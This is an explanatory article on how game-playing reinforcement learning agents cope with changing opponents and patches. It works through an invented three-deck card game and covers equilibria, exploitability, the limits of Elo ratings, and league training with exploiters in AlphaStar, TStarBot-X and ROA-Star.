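# Game-playing agents when opponents' strategies or the metagame change

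## Why an agent's opponents are part of its training data

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses moves for one side in a competitive game. Early agents followed hand-written rules and searched ahead from the current position. Many later ones learned from very large numbers of games, often played against copies of themselves. Agents that learned this way have beaten leading professionals at Go, reached the grandmaster rank in the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, and mastered a restricted version of Dota 2, a battle game between two teams of five.

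An agent's win record reflects its play against particular opponents in a particular version of the game. Players think of new strategies and developers change the game, so an agent that won last month can lose this month even though its code hasn't changed.

The *metagame* is the mix of strategies, decks, teams or characters that players use at a given time. According to *A Framework for Predicting the Impact of Game Balance Changes* (Saravanan and Guzdial, 2024), it changes as players invent counters to the dominant strategies, and then counters to whichever of those succeed. It also changes when developers release patches that add or adjust characters, sometimes with unintended effects. A *strategy shift* occurs when opponents play differently while the game's rules and content stay the same. A *content shift* occurs when a patch, new card, new character or new map changes the game, and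 play changes with it. Both show up as a falling win rate, which makes them easy to confuse, but they call for different defences, and game theory offers a strong one only against strategy shift.

### Learning against a fixed opponent

A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards, without being told which moves are right. At each step it observes the state of the game (or the part its player is allowed to see), picks an action and receives a number called the reward. It picks actions using its *policy*, usually a neural network that takes the observation as input and outputs a probability for each available action. Training adjusts the network to increase the expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards.

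Rewards can be very sparse. Haluška and Schmid (2024), in *Learning to Beat ByteRL*, trained agents for the battles of Legends of Code and Magic, a small card game designed for AI research. Their agent takes 244 numbers describing the battle as input and chooses among 145 coded actions. Every move earns a reward of 0 except the last, which earns +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

One common way to turn such signals into skill is the policy gradient, whose mathematics Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out. The agent plays with its current policy, and training then changes the network's parameters in the direction given by

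average of ∇ log π(a | s) · Q(s, a).

Here s is a state, a is an action, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy plays a in s. Q(s, a) is the agent's expected return after playing a in s and then following its policy. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the parameter change that makes action a more probable. A high Q gives that change a large weight, and a negative Q reverses it.

The formula depends on the agent's opponents in two ways, although it has no explicit term for them. First, it averages over the states the agent reaches, which are partly determined by its opponents. Second, Q depends on what the opponents do next. For example, a bluff has a high Q against players who fold but a low one against players who call.

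The same point has an exact form. Ding writes the rule of a two-player game as P(s′ | s, a, b), the probability of moving to state s′ when the agent plays a and its opponent plays b. Suppose the opponent picks b with fixed probabilities ν(b | s). Seen from the agent's seat, the next state then follows the rule

P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ ν(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b), summed over the opponent's actions b.

The opponent's move no longer appears on the left-hand side. It has become one more source of chance, like the shuffling of a deck, so the agent faces an ordinary one-player problem. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that if the other players' policies are stationary, the agent can treat those players as part of the world and use a standard learning algorithm. The solution to this one-player problem is the *best response* to ν, the policy that scores highest against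 this fixed opponent or fixed mix of opponents.

If a different policy replaces ν, P′ changes even though the rules of the game do not. The agent reaches different states, some of which it never visited in training, and its old estimates of Q may be wrong even in familiar states. A new opponent therefore gives a learned policy a new data distribution, much as night-time photographs do for an image classifier trained only on daylight ones. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states more generally that an agent's expected return can change even when the game and the agent's own policy do not. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, add that changes in the opponents' strategies change the agent's learning target.

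Opponents that learn during training add a further difficulty, because the usual proofs that reinforcement learning converges assume a fixed P′. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) points out that these proofs no longer apply once the other players adapt. *Self-play*, which trains an agent against current or past copies of itself, has this problem too, but it supplies as many opponents as training needs, at roughly the agent's own level. Its drawback is a narrow *opponent population* (the set of opponents an agent meets and how often it meets each), so the agent learns from the positions that players like itself bring about.

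### Three decks

This section uses an invented card game with three decks as its example. Aggro attacks from the first turn, Control survives early attacks and wins late, and Combo collects a few cards that together win the game. The table gives the chance that the row's deck beats the column's deck.

| | Aggro | Control | Combo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggro | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Control | 60% | 50% | 40% |
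| Combo | 40% | 60% | 50% |

Suppose an agent trains against a field of 50% Aggro, 25% Control and 25% Combo. Control wins 0.5 × 60% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.25 × 40% = 52.5% of its games. The same calculation gives 50% for Aggro and 47.5% for Combo, so Control is the best response. A learner that maximises its win rate against this field ends up playing Control every time, for an edge of 2.5 percentage points, because there is no reason in its training data to keep the other decks as options.

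Players then react by moving to the deck that beats Control, and the field becomes 50% Combo, 25% Aggro and 25% Control. The agent's deck now wins 0.5 × 40% + 0.25 × 60% + 0.25 × 50% = 47.5% of its games. This is a pure strategy shift because no entry in the table has changed. Retraining would produce Aggro, which wins 52.5% against the new field, until enough players took up Control again. An agent that only computes the best response to the latest field can repeat this cycle forever without getting any better at the game.

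The loop exists because the game is *non-transitive*. Control beats Aggro and Aggro beats Combo, but Combo beats Control. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) separates transitive games, where if A beats B and B beats C then A always beats C, from cyclic ones such as rock-paper-scissors, and observes that real games tend to be a mix of the two. Almost any sensible deck beats a pile of random cards, while the cycles occur among the sensible decks. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) lists StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II as games where cyclic behaviour has appeared in practice.

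Go programs can also beat one another in a cycle. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes a cycle among two variants of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and a separate program called Zen. The variant that used a value network (which estimates who is winning) beat the variant that used a policy network (which proposes moves) in 70% of games. The policy-network variant beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value-network variant in 60% of games.

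One remedy is to train against a range of opponents instead of only the latest one. Fictitious self-play also trains the agent against its past versions, and the league used to train the StarCraft II agent AlphaStar added opponents trained to find weaknesses. Both methods aim for a policy that doesn't depend on guessing which opponents the agent will face.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

In the three-deck game, one such policy is to pick a deck uniformly at random before each game. Against Aggro, this mix wins (50% + 60% + 40%) / 3 = 50% of games. It also wins 50% against Control and Combo, and therefore against any field. If both players use the mix, neither can gain by switching alone, which is the definition of a *Nash equilibrium*.

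For two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the equilibrium comes with a guarantee. Let u(π, σ) be the expected result of policy π against policy σ. Ding gives the minimax theorem, which for this case reads

max over π of min over σ of u(π, σ) = min over σ of max over π of u(π, σ) = v.

The number v is the value of the game. A player who uses an equilibrium policy gets at least v on average, no matter who the opponent is or how often they change strategy. For the three decks, v is 50%. An equilibrium policy is a strong defence against strategy shift because it needs no information about the opponents.

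Even so, the equal mix doesn't take advantage of a weak field. Against nothing but Aggro, it still wins 50%, while Control would win 60%. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, found a similar shortfall in Leduc, a miniature poker game, where a nearly exact equilibrium policy took only about 30% of the available winnings from a weak learned agent. Agents can do better than this against weak players without giving up much safety. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent trained to profit from poor play. In Leduc, it came close to breaking even against a computed equilibrium policy and won more than the baseline agent did from every weak opponent in the test.

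Now the developers print a new card that raises Aggro's win rate against Control from 40% to 55%. Aggro already beat Combo, so it now beats both rivals, and the new equilibrium is to play Aggro every time. Before the new card, no change in opponents' strategies could give them an edge over the equal mix. Now the mix wins only (50% + 45% + 40%) / 3 = 45% of games against an Aggro player. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee applies to a fixed table of win rates, and the new card changed the table.

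The loss may come some time after the new card does. If the field is one third of each deck when the card comes out, and players are slow to notice, the old mix still wins exactly 50%, because it is playing against a copy of itself. It would also win 50% against a field of pure Aggro under the old cards. Its win rate falls to 45% only when the new card and the new field are combined. A win rate that declines for weeks after a patch may therefore seem to come from players slowly finding better strategies, and they are finding them, but the patch is still the cause. Telling the two apart would require replaying the old opponents under the new rules and the new opponents under the old rules, which a public ladder seldom allows.

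Rule changes are the most serious limit of the Nash guarantee, and much of the theory leaves them out. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) notes that work on games often assumes the underlying system is stationary even as the players change. If that system can change too, there may be no fixed equilibrium to find.

The guarantee also holds only for two players. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone, but a player may still lose when several others deviate. Suppose three people each call heads or tails, and the odd one out pays the other two. Everyone calling heads is an equilibrium, and so is everyone calling tails, but a player who calls heads when the other two call tails pays every time. Diplomacy has the same problem on a larger scale, with seven players and many conventions.

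Size is the remaining obstacle. Timbers and colleagues put no-limit Texas hold'em for two players at about 10^160 decision points. In a game that large an agent has at best an approximate equilibrium, and the guarantee weakens by the size of the error. That error has a name, *exploitability*, and for a two-player zero-sum game it has a formula:

exploitability(π) = v − min over σ of u(π, σ).

The exploitability of π is how much more than the value of the game a best response gains against it. When the two seats differ, as with the first and second player in chess, Timbers and colleagues compute the shortfall for each seat and take the average. With the three decks, always playing Control has an exploitability of 10 percentage points, because it wins only 40% of games against Combo. The equal mix has an exploitability of 0, which rises to 5 points once the new card is out.

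Exploitability measures only an agent's worst case. Timbers and colleagues give the example of two chess programs, a strong one that loses to one clever line of play and one that resigns every game. Both are maximally exploitable, but anyone choosing between them would also want to know how hard the clever line is to find.

### Why averages and ratings mislead

Most reports of an agent's strength give an average win rate or a rating. An average win rate weights each opponent by how often it appears in the test, so it depends on the test field as much as on the agent. Against a field of 80% Aggro, 10% Control and 10% Combo, the Control deck wins 57% of its games, but its exploitability is still 10 points. In this example, the average rises as the field shifts towards Aggro, the only deck that Control beats.

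The Elo system, which chess made familiar, replaces the average with a single number r for each player. It predicts that player i beats player j with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((r(j) − r(i)) / 400)),

and after every game it moves both ratings in proportion to the gap between the result and the prediction. Since one number per player can only put players in a line, it cannot express a cycle. If each of the three decks plays the others equally often, all three get the same rating, and Elo then predicts 50% for pairings that in truth stand at 60 to 40. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same failure in the Go programs. Elo made the policy-network variant the favourite over the value-network variant, and the value-network variant the favourite over Zen, and it had the wrong winner both times.

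Ratings can mispredict how often one agent beats another even in a game without cycles. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) uses an example where A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Ratings that fit the first two results would imply that A beats C only about 57% of the time.

An agent's rating can also change when the agent itself hasn't. Balduzzi and colleagues show that adding copies of the opponent an agent beats most heavily inflates its rating. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the ratings of unchanged agents varied significantly when the researchers altered the set of agents in the tournament. A drop in Elo after a metagame change may therefore reflect which other agents were in the pool. Some ranking methods do not assume transitivity, and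 Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used two of them to rank search algorithms across more than 400 games. But any single ranking still discards information about which agents lose to which.

### Cross-play, held-out opponents and trained exploiters

The simplest fix is to report the result of every pairing in *cross-play*, where each of a set of separately trained agents plays each of the others. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) does this for Pokémon's official tournament format, with 100 games per pairing. Among agents trained with a single team, the one with the highest Elo rating, 1768, had first learned to imitate human games and then practised against its own past versions. It lost 83 of 100 games to an agent rated 1717 that had only practised against its own past versions. The Elo formula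 predicts that the higher-rated agent would win about 57 of them.

The table also contained a cycle. The top-rated agent beat a third agent, trained with the double oracle method, by 83 to 17, and the double-oracle agent beat the one rated 1717 by 62 to 38. With 100 games, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so even the closest of these results is unlikely to be luck. Cross-play cannot reveal a strategy that none of the agents in the table uses, and agents trained in similar ways may well share a blind spot.

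*Held-out opponents* are opponents, teams or decks that researchers keep out of training and use only for testing. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program that plays capture-the-flag with three boats a side. Programs from one existing system, ShinkaEvolve, won 56.1% of their games against ten test opponents. They won 78.0% against the five opponents used during development, but 34.2% against the five held out. Li and colleagues' own system adds each new champion to the pool of opponents that later programs must face. With the same language model, it produced programs that won 61.7% of their games against the five held-out opponents.

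Win rates in self-play can hide a much steeper fall in performance against other opponents. *Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) trained two agents against each other in a small game of painting tiles on a ten-by-ten grid. After 8,000 training games, one agent won 73.5% of its games against an opponent that moved at random and was not used in training. After 12,000, it won 21.6%. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout, because the two agents specialised against each other at the same pace.

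Singh then put the random player into 20% of the training games, and the agents' win rate against it recovered to 77.1%, averaged over ten runs, so a little variety in opponents can prevent the collapse. The result is weaker evidence that the agents could now handle unfamiliar opponents, because they had trained against the random player.

A similar caution applies to fixed test pools. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark from 1,920 archived programs that people had written for 12 games, and they froze the opponents' ratings. Because the opponents don't change, a higher score can only come from a change in the tested program, which makes the benchmark useful for tracking progress. But the tested systems may practise against programs from the same pool used to grade them, so a first place is weak evidence of how well a system would play against opponents from elsewhere.

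An *exploiter* is an agent trained only to beat one particular agent or group of agents, in order to expose their weaknesses. A held-out opponent, by contrast, is built without information about the agent it faces. Researchers freeze the target and train the exploiter against it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which works because a frozen opponent is just an environment. The amount the exploiter wins beyond the value of the game is a lower-bound estimate of the target's exploitability, since a better exploiter might win more. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) gives this caveat about its own tests of an agent for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game.

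How loose the bound is depends on the game. Timbers and colleagues checked theirs in Leduc and Liar's Dice, which are small enough for an exact calculation, and their neural-network exploiters recovered between 86% and 97% of the true figure. In chess, the exploiter learned to beat a version of their agent from early in its training but could not beat later versions. Those versions were still beatable, since even the full agent could beat Stockfish, a standard chess program, only up to level 5. According to the researchers, an exploiter that never wins receives no signal to learn from. An exploiter's failure alone is therefore poor evidence that the target is safe.

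It helps to start an exploiter from a policy learned by imitation. Haluška and Schmid first taught their exploiter to copy the target, and Angliss and colleagues started their Pokémon exploiters from a policy that imitates human games. The Pokémon exploiters won about 100% of their games against each of the four agents they attacked, all of which were the top-rated agents for their number of training teams.

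That number is alarming, but an exploiter gets millions of practice steps against a target that never changes, and few human opponents get that. On a public ladder, players might not notice the same weakness for a long time. But one determined group might be enough to find it, as in Go, where researchers found a single unfamiliar strategy that beats a superhuman program.

An exploiter's result also applies only to the version of the game it trained on. Before the new card, no exploiter could have gained anything against the equal mix of three decks, however long it trained. An exploiter trained the day after could win 55% of its games against the same mix just by learning to play Aggro.

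## StarCraft II: training against a league that contains exploiters

In StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers, gather resources, build an army and try to destroy all of the other's buildings. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) with different units. Players see only the areas near their own units and buildings. Some armies counter others, as decks do in a card game, so players benefit from scouting what the opponent is building.

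DeepMind's agent AlphaStar reached the top league of human players in 2019. Researchers often train an exploiter against a finished agent to test it. DeepMind instead trained exploiters alongside AlphaStar and added them to its opponents, so that it could learn to fix the weaknesses they found.

### From self-play to a pool of opponents

Plain self-play improves an agent quickly, but the agent may lose the ability to beat its own earlier versions. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an article for general readers, describes how this forgetting can make an agent go round in a cycle, like the one among the three card decks, without real progress. In StarCraft, an agent may also drop a strategy that takes a long time to learn for one that improves quickly. It then gets less practice with the dropped strategy, which makes it look even worse.

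*Fictitious self-play* trains the agent against an equal mix of all its past versions. For example, a pool for the three-deck game, in which Control beats Aggro, Combo beats Control and Aggro beats Combo, each 60% of the time, might start with one Aggro deck. Each round adds the deck that does best against the whole pool, and ties go to the deck that has gone longest without being added. The pool gains two Control decks, then three Combo, three Aggro and three more Control. No deck wins more than 50.8% of its games against the resulting mix of four Aggro decks, five Control and three Combo. A learner that trained only against its latest version could still lose 60% of its games to a counter.

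*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) points out that this mix converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The guarantee doesn't cover the newest member of the mix, which in the example is always a single deck that another deck beats. Fictitious self-play also wastes practice because, as the pool grows, the agent spends more of its games on old versions that it beats almost every time.

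Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a more general method called *policy-space response oracles*. It starts with one policy, which moves at random, and repeats four steps:

1. Play the policies in the pool against one another and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Use the table to choose a mix of the policies, for example its Nash equilibrium.
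3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from that mix.
4. Add the new policy to the pool.

Older methods differ only in how they weight the policies a learner trains against. Equal weights give fictitious play, while putting all the weight on the newest policy makes the learner train only against its latest version. Weights taken from the Nash equilibrium give *double oracle*, which one of the Pokémon agents in VGC-Bench uses.

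With the three decks, double oracle starts with Aggro and adds Control, which beats it. The equilibrium of those two decks is Control alone, so the method next adds Combo, which beats Control. The equilibrium of all three is playing each deck equally often, and no deck beats that mix. Double oracle had to list every deck in the game to find this equilibrium, and Lanctot and colleagues note that in the worst case it has to list every strategy.

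Double oracle can also leave gaps in an agent's training. When it trained the Combo player, Aggro had a weight of zero, so the Combo player got no practice against the deck that beats it. More generally, Lanctot and colleagues warn that responses to an equilibrium mix may play badly in parts of the game that no equilibrium strategy reaches. They therefore gave every policy in the pool a minimum share of the games.

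*Population-based training* creates variety by giving agents different objectives, which it learns or adjusts during training (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020, *TStarBot-X*). DeepMind used it to train several agents at once, in competition with one another, to play Capture the Flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena. The agents' pseudo-rewards (extra rewards on top of the final result) evolved during training. These rewards helped because a win or loss at the end of a long game gives little information about which actions led to it.

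AlphaStar's league keeps the growing pool and the payoff table, but some agents have different goals from others. DeepMind compares the exploiters to a friend who helps a StarCraft player practise by exposing the player's flaws instead of trying to beat everyone.

### Choosing opponents by win rate

The league picks most opponents by *prioritised fictitious self-play*. Let x be the learner's win rate against a given past player. The learner meets that player with probability

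f(x) / (sum of f over all candidate players),

where f is a weighting function. Vinyals and colleagues used two such functions:

f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p and f_var(x) = x(1 − x).

Suppose the learner beats three candidates 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With p = 1, f_hard gives them weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4. The table shows the resulting shares of the learner's games.

| Weighting | 90% win rate | 50% win rate | 20% win rate |
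|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (fictitious self-play) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| f_hard, p = 1 | 7% | 36% | 57% |
| f_hard, p = 2 | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| f_var | 18% | 50% | 32% |

The default weighting, f_hard, gives the most games to the hardest opponents and none to opponents the learner always beats. This pushes the learner to raise its worst result instead of its average, so it approximates the minimax goal behind a Nash equilibrium.

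The difference matters most when a dangerous opponent is rare. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games against 99 past players but only 20% against a single exploiter. Equal sampling gives the exploiter 1% of the games, so the agent could ignore it with almost no effect on its average win rate. With f_hard, the exploiter's share rises to about 7% for p = 1 and 39% for p = 2.

But a learner that loses nearly every game gets little information about which actions help. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, Vinyals and colleagues used f_var, which favours opponents about as strong as the learner.

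### Main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters

Every agent in the league starts as a copy of an imitation policy, a network trained to predict human players' actions. Vinyals and colleagues trained it on 971,000 recorded games from the top 22% of players. The network can also take as input a strategy summary called z, which lists the first 20 buildings and units a human player made and what appeared later in the game. During reinforcement learning, main agents sometimes earn extra reward for following a z drawn from human games, which keeps many openings in use.

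The league has three kinds of learner. Each regularly adds a frozen copy of itself to the pool as a past player.

| Learner | Opponents | When it adds a frozen copy | Return to the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% self-play, 50% prioritised play against all past players, 15% prioritised play against forgotten players and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
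| Main exploiter | The current main agents, or their past versions when it needs easier games | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
| League exploiter | Prioritised play against all past players | After beating every past player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

A forgotten player is a past main agent that the current one can no longer beat. If there are no forgotten players or strong exploiters, the main agent spends that 15% of its games on self-play.

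Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents. At first they may lose almost every game, so they also practise against older main agents, especially when their chance of winning is below 20%. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. Neither kind has to play well in general. An exploiter with one surprise attack is useful even if a simple defence stops it, because the main agent has to learn that defence. The resets return exploiters to human-like play, from which they may find a different weakness.

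For each race, the researchers trained one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The 12 learners ran for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's TPU chips, and created almost 900 players.

### How much the exploiters helped

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of each part of the method by training versions without it. They compared whole leagues mainly by *relative population performance*, which is the expected result when two populations meet, each playing its equilibrium mix of agents, as calculated from the payoff table between them. A league of main agents alone scored 6%. Adding main exploiters raised the score to 35%, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 62%. With the same additions, the main agent's Elo rating rose from 1540 to 1693 and then to 1824.

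The large gain in the league's score shows that exploiters added strategies that main agents had not found by themselves. The Elo gain is harder to interpret because the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, and an agent trained with league exploiters was already familiar with that kind of opponent.

A second comparison used only main agents and varied how they chose opponents. To measure forgetting, the researchers took an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged it over training.

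| Training method | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1143 | 69% |
| Prioritised fictitious self-play | 1273 | 70% |
| Plain self-play | 1519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced a strong agent that tended to lose to some earlier version of itself. Fictitious self-play largely prevented this but learned much more slowly. An even mix of the two matched the best method in both strength and results against earlier versions, which explains why AlphaStar's main agents used both. Ratings alone would not have revealed the forgetting, because plain self-play was rated only 21 points below the mix.

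These experiments were much smaller than the full run. They used one map, included only Protoss against Protoss games, and stopped at 10 billion steps. A main agent in the full run took about 190 billion steps, based on the reported speed of 50,000 steps a second. The benefit of exploiters might have been larger or smaller over the longer run.

In the full league's payoff table, Protoss players formed about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, with a win rate of at least 70% at each step. Only about 200 cycles consisted entirely of main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, and the league's equilibrium gave little weight to old players, so the main agents seem to have avoided getting stuck in a cycle as plain self-play does.

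The researchers also tested the main agents against 17 held-out strategies, including a cannon rush (an early attack with defensive towers) and early flying units. They trained a separate agent for each strategy, without exploiters, and counted a strategy as beaten if the main agent won more than 80 of 160 games. The share of beaten strategies rose steadily during training. This test is better evidence of robustness than results inside the league, although the held-out agents came from the same learning method and the same human data.

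Vinyals and colleagues also interpreted the main exploiters' declining performance as a sign of robustness. The decline could mean that the main agents had fewer weaknesses, or that the exploiters had become worse at finding them. Later work on StarCraft found evidence for the second explanation.

### What the ladder test measured

The final agents played on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking service, against people who had agreed to take part. AlphaStar won 25 of 30 games as Protoss (rating 6,275), 18 of 30 as Terran (6,048) and 18 of 30 as Zerg (5,835). These ratings placed it above 99.8% of ranked players. The imitation policy alone had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of players.

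The agents played on anonymous accounts against opponents chosen by the matchmaking system. The researchers had stopped an earlier test, held halfway through training, after the agents' anonymity broke down. For the final test they spread the games over several accounts, partly to avoid recognition. Vinyals and colleagues write that they wanted to estimate strength under "approximately stationary conditions", and that the test does not directly measure how far people could exploit the agent in repeated play.

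The result therefore shows that AlphaStar could handle the mix of strategies on the European ladder in 2019, a hard test for an agent that had never trained against people. It does not show how AlphaStar would do if the same players faced it repeatedly, studied its games and changed their strategies. The preliminary version won all ten games against two professionals in December 2018, but one of them, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, later beat an early prototype with a restricted camera. He said he could still spot some weaknesses in the final version.

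The ladder test gives even less information about content shift. The human games used for imitation came from StarCraft II versions 4.8.2 to 4.8.6, and the ladder games took place on balance patch 4.9.3. The game had changed in between, but the paper gives only a broad range of versions, 4.8.2 to 4.10, for all the collected data. The researchers did not compare the same agent before and after a patch. Blizzard, the game's developer, had also changed the set of official maps a few weeks before the test. The researchers did not retrain AlphaStar, but of the seven maps in use, it played only on the four that remained from the old set. This was within the normal rules, which require players to select at least four maps, but it meant that AlphaStar never had to play on a new map.

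### Smaller leagues and more focused exploiters

Han and colleagues at Tencent tried to reproduce the league with far less computing power. Their agent, TStarBot-X, played only Zerg against Zerg on one map and trained on 288 GPUs, compared with AlphaStar's 3,072 TPU cores. They first copied AlphaStar's mix of main agents and exploiters. The main agent kept improving, but within five days most of the league's players were building the same five kinds of unit.

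The exploiters had too little time to catch up with the main agent, which trained continuously while each exploiter started again from the imitation policy. Training an exploiter for as many steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days per attempt. Exploiters trained for less time could hardly compete, and the gap grew as training went on.

Han and colleagues changed how exploiters start in two ways. They trained six more imitation policies, each on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy, and started some exploiters from these. Others continued from an earlier exploiter instead of starting over. One type continued from a past exploiter that beat the main agent in 20% to 50% of games, so it was strong enough to be useful but had room to improve. The new league produced 117 players in 33 days, and they used a much wider range of units.

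The final agent won four of five games against a player with the high rank of master, and an earlier version had won all five against another. Both people played Zerg, which neither specialised in, so these results are weaker than they look.

TStarBot-X also showed that an exploiter can distort the main agent's play. For a time, the agent built defences against air attack whenever an opponent walled off its base, even if it had seen no flying units. It had learned this as a good response to a strong exploiter in the league, which walled off its base and then launched a fast air attack.

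In 2023, Huang, Wu and colleagues addressed the exploiters' difficulties more directly in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, which introduced an agent called ROA-Star. When they rebuilt AlphaStar's league, its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. The researchers suggest that an exploiter searching the whole game freely has little chance against a strong opponent, so they assigned most exploiters a strategy to try.

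These *goal-conditioned exploiters* each receive a strategy summary z from a set of 193 human strategies and keep it until their next reset. There are two types:

- Exploitative exploiters start from the current main agent and take one of its most successful strategies. They look for weaknesses in how it controls its units.
- Explorative exploiters start from the imitation policy and take a strategy that the main agent carries out badly. They look for plans that the main agent has neglected.

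At each reset, an exploiter has a 50% chance of becoming explorative, a 30% chance of becoming exploitative and a 20% chance of searching freely as in AlphaStar. Explorative exploiters are given a list of buildings and units, and earn reward for each one they make in the right order, up to their first mistake. On six unusual strategies, once they had completed the earlier items, they made the last item correctly between 50% and 80% of the time. Exploiters trained with AlphaStar's reward, which measures overall similarity to the list, never made the last item correctly.

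Huang and colleagues trained ROA-Star for 50 days and their copy of AlphaStar for ten, with the same computing resources. For a fair comparison, they tested both main agents as they stood after ten days against every player the two leagues had produced by then.

| Measure | AlphaStar copy | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Worst win rate against any one player | 1% | 44% |
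| Relative population performance | 0.22 | 0.78 |

The average win rates differ by 14 points, and the worst ones by 43. The AlphaStar copy did well against most players but lost almost every game to at least one. A ladder rating could easily fail to reflect such a weakness if few players used the strategy that exploits it. The copy had much less training than the original AlphaStar, so the 1% win rate does not apply to the agent that played on Battle.net.

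Some of the improvement came from a second change, a separate network that predicts what the opponent is building. ROA-Star earns reward for scouting that improves this prediction. Adding only this change to the AlphaStar copy raised its win rate against one specialised opponent from 22% to 52%, and against three others by 6 to 10 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues also tested repeated play against the same opponents, which AlphaStar's ladder games had not covered. Three professionals, ranked 19th, 25th and 39th in the world among Protoss players, each played 20 games against the ROA-Star agent from the end of the 50 days, in two sessions a week apart. They could watch replays and plan between games, and the researchers encouraged them to try different strategies. The agent led each of them at first, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played. It won 10 of the 20 games against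 each of two players and 12 against the third.

This measures strategy shift directly, because the agent and the game stayed the same while the opponents adapted. Huang and colleagues conclude that the professionals found no strategy that continually beat ROA-Star. The 20 games support that conclusion, but the win rate was falling, so the result might have been different after 100. ROA-Star also won three of five games in a separate match against the second-ranked Protoss player, but five games are too few to settle the question.

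### League training in 2026

By 2026, researchers were using leagues for robots as well as games. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses prioritised sampling to keep the drones from practising against past versions that are far too weak or too strong. Many of these leagues have no exploiters and get their variety from other sources.

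*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws 75% of training opponents from past versions of the learner. The rest come from 20 fixed policies, four of which learned to set fast lap times without regard to opponents. The fixed policies add variety, because opponents from self-play tend to race in similar ways. Agents that trained together learned to coordinate, but this coordination did not carry over to races against other agents.

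The poker agent *AlphaExploitem* uses a league that keeps only the highest-rated players. A new version enters by replacing the lowest-rated member. The league gets stronger over time but loses weak players with unusual habits, which a poker agent needs in order to learn to profit from mistakes. The agent therefore also trains against hand-written weak players and a longer record of its own past versions.

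*Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) uses scripted opponents for a similar purpose. Its agent trains in 40 parallel games against hand-written bots and in 16 against past versions of itself or a strong existing agent. Six other opponents are held out of training for the final test.

Without such a test, a league's progress is hard to judge. Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues (2026), in *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining*, trained simulated humanoid robots to play tag against a league of 32 past versions, using f_hard with p = 2. The learner's Elo rose for about 5,000 rounds and then stayed near 1200, but its behaviour kept changing. Around round 19,000 the chaser began to catch earlier evaders more often, and around round 39,000 the evader began to escape earlier chasers.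 The flat rating could mean that both roles were steadily improving or that they were slowly cycling. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it had only one training run and no opponents from outside the league.

### How large a league must be

An agent can only practise against strategies that are in its league. How many it needs depends on how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that games people enjoy share a common shape when strategies are arranged vertically by strength and the width at each height shows how many cycles there are. The shape is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything. It is widest at middling strength, where many styles counter one another, and narrows again towards the best play.

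The simplest version of the theory divides strategies into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. The learner keeps a population of fixed size and repeatedly replaces one member with a new strategy that beats all the members. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that this process reaches the top layer if the population is large enough. If some member is already above the widest layer, the population must be at least as large as the lowest layer it still occupies. Otherwise, it must be at least as large as the widest layer.

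The three decks show why. If the population is only Control, Combo beats it, Aggro then beats Combo, and the cycle can repeat forever. If the population contains all three decks, none beats every member, because no deck beats itself. A newcomer that beats all three must come from a higher layer, for example a player who handles the same cards better.

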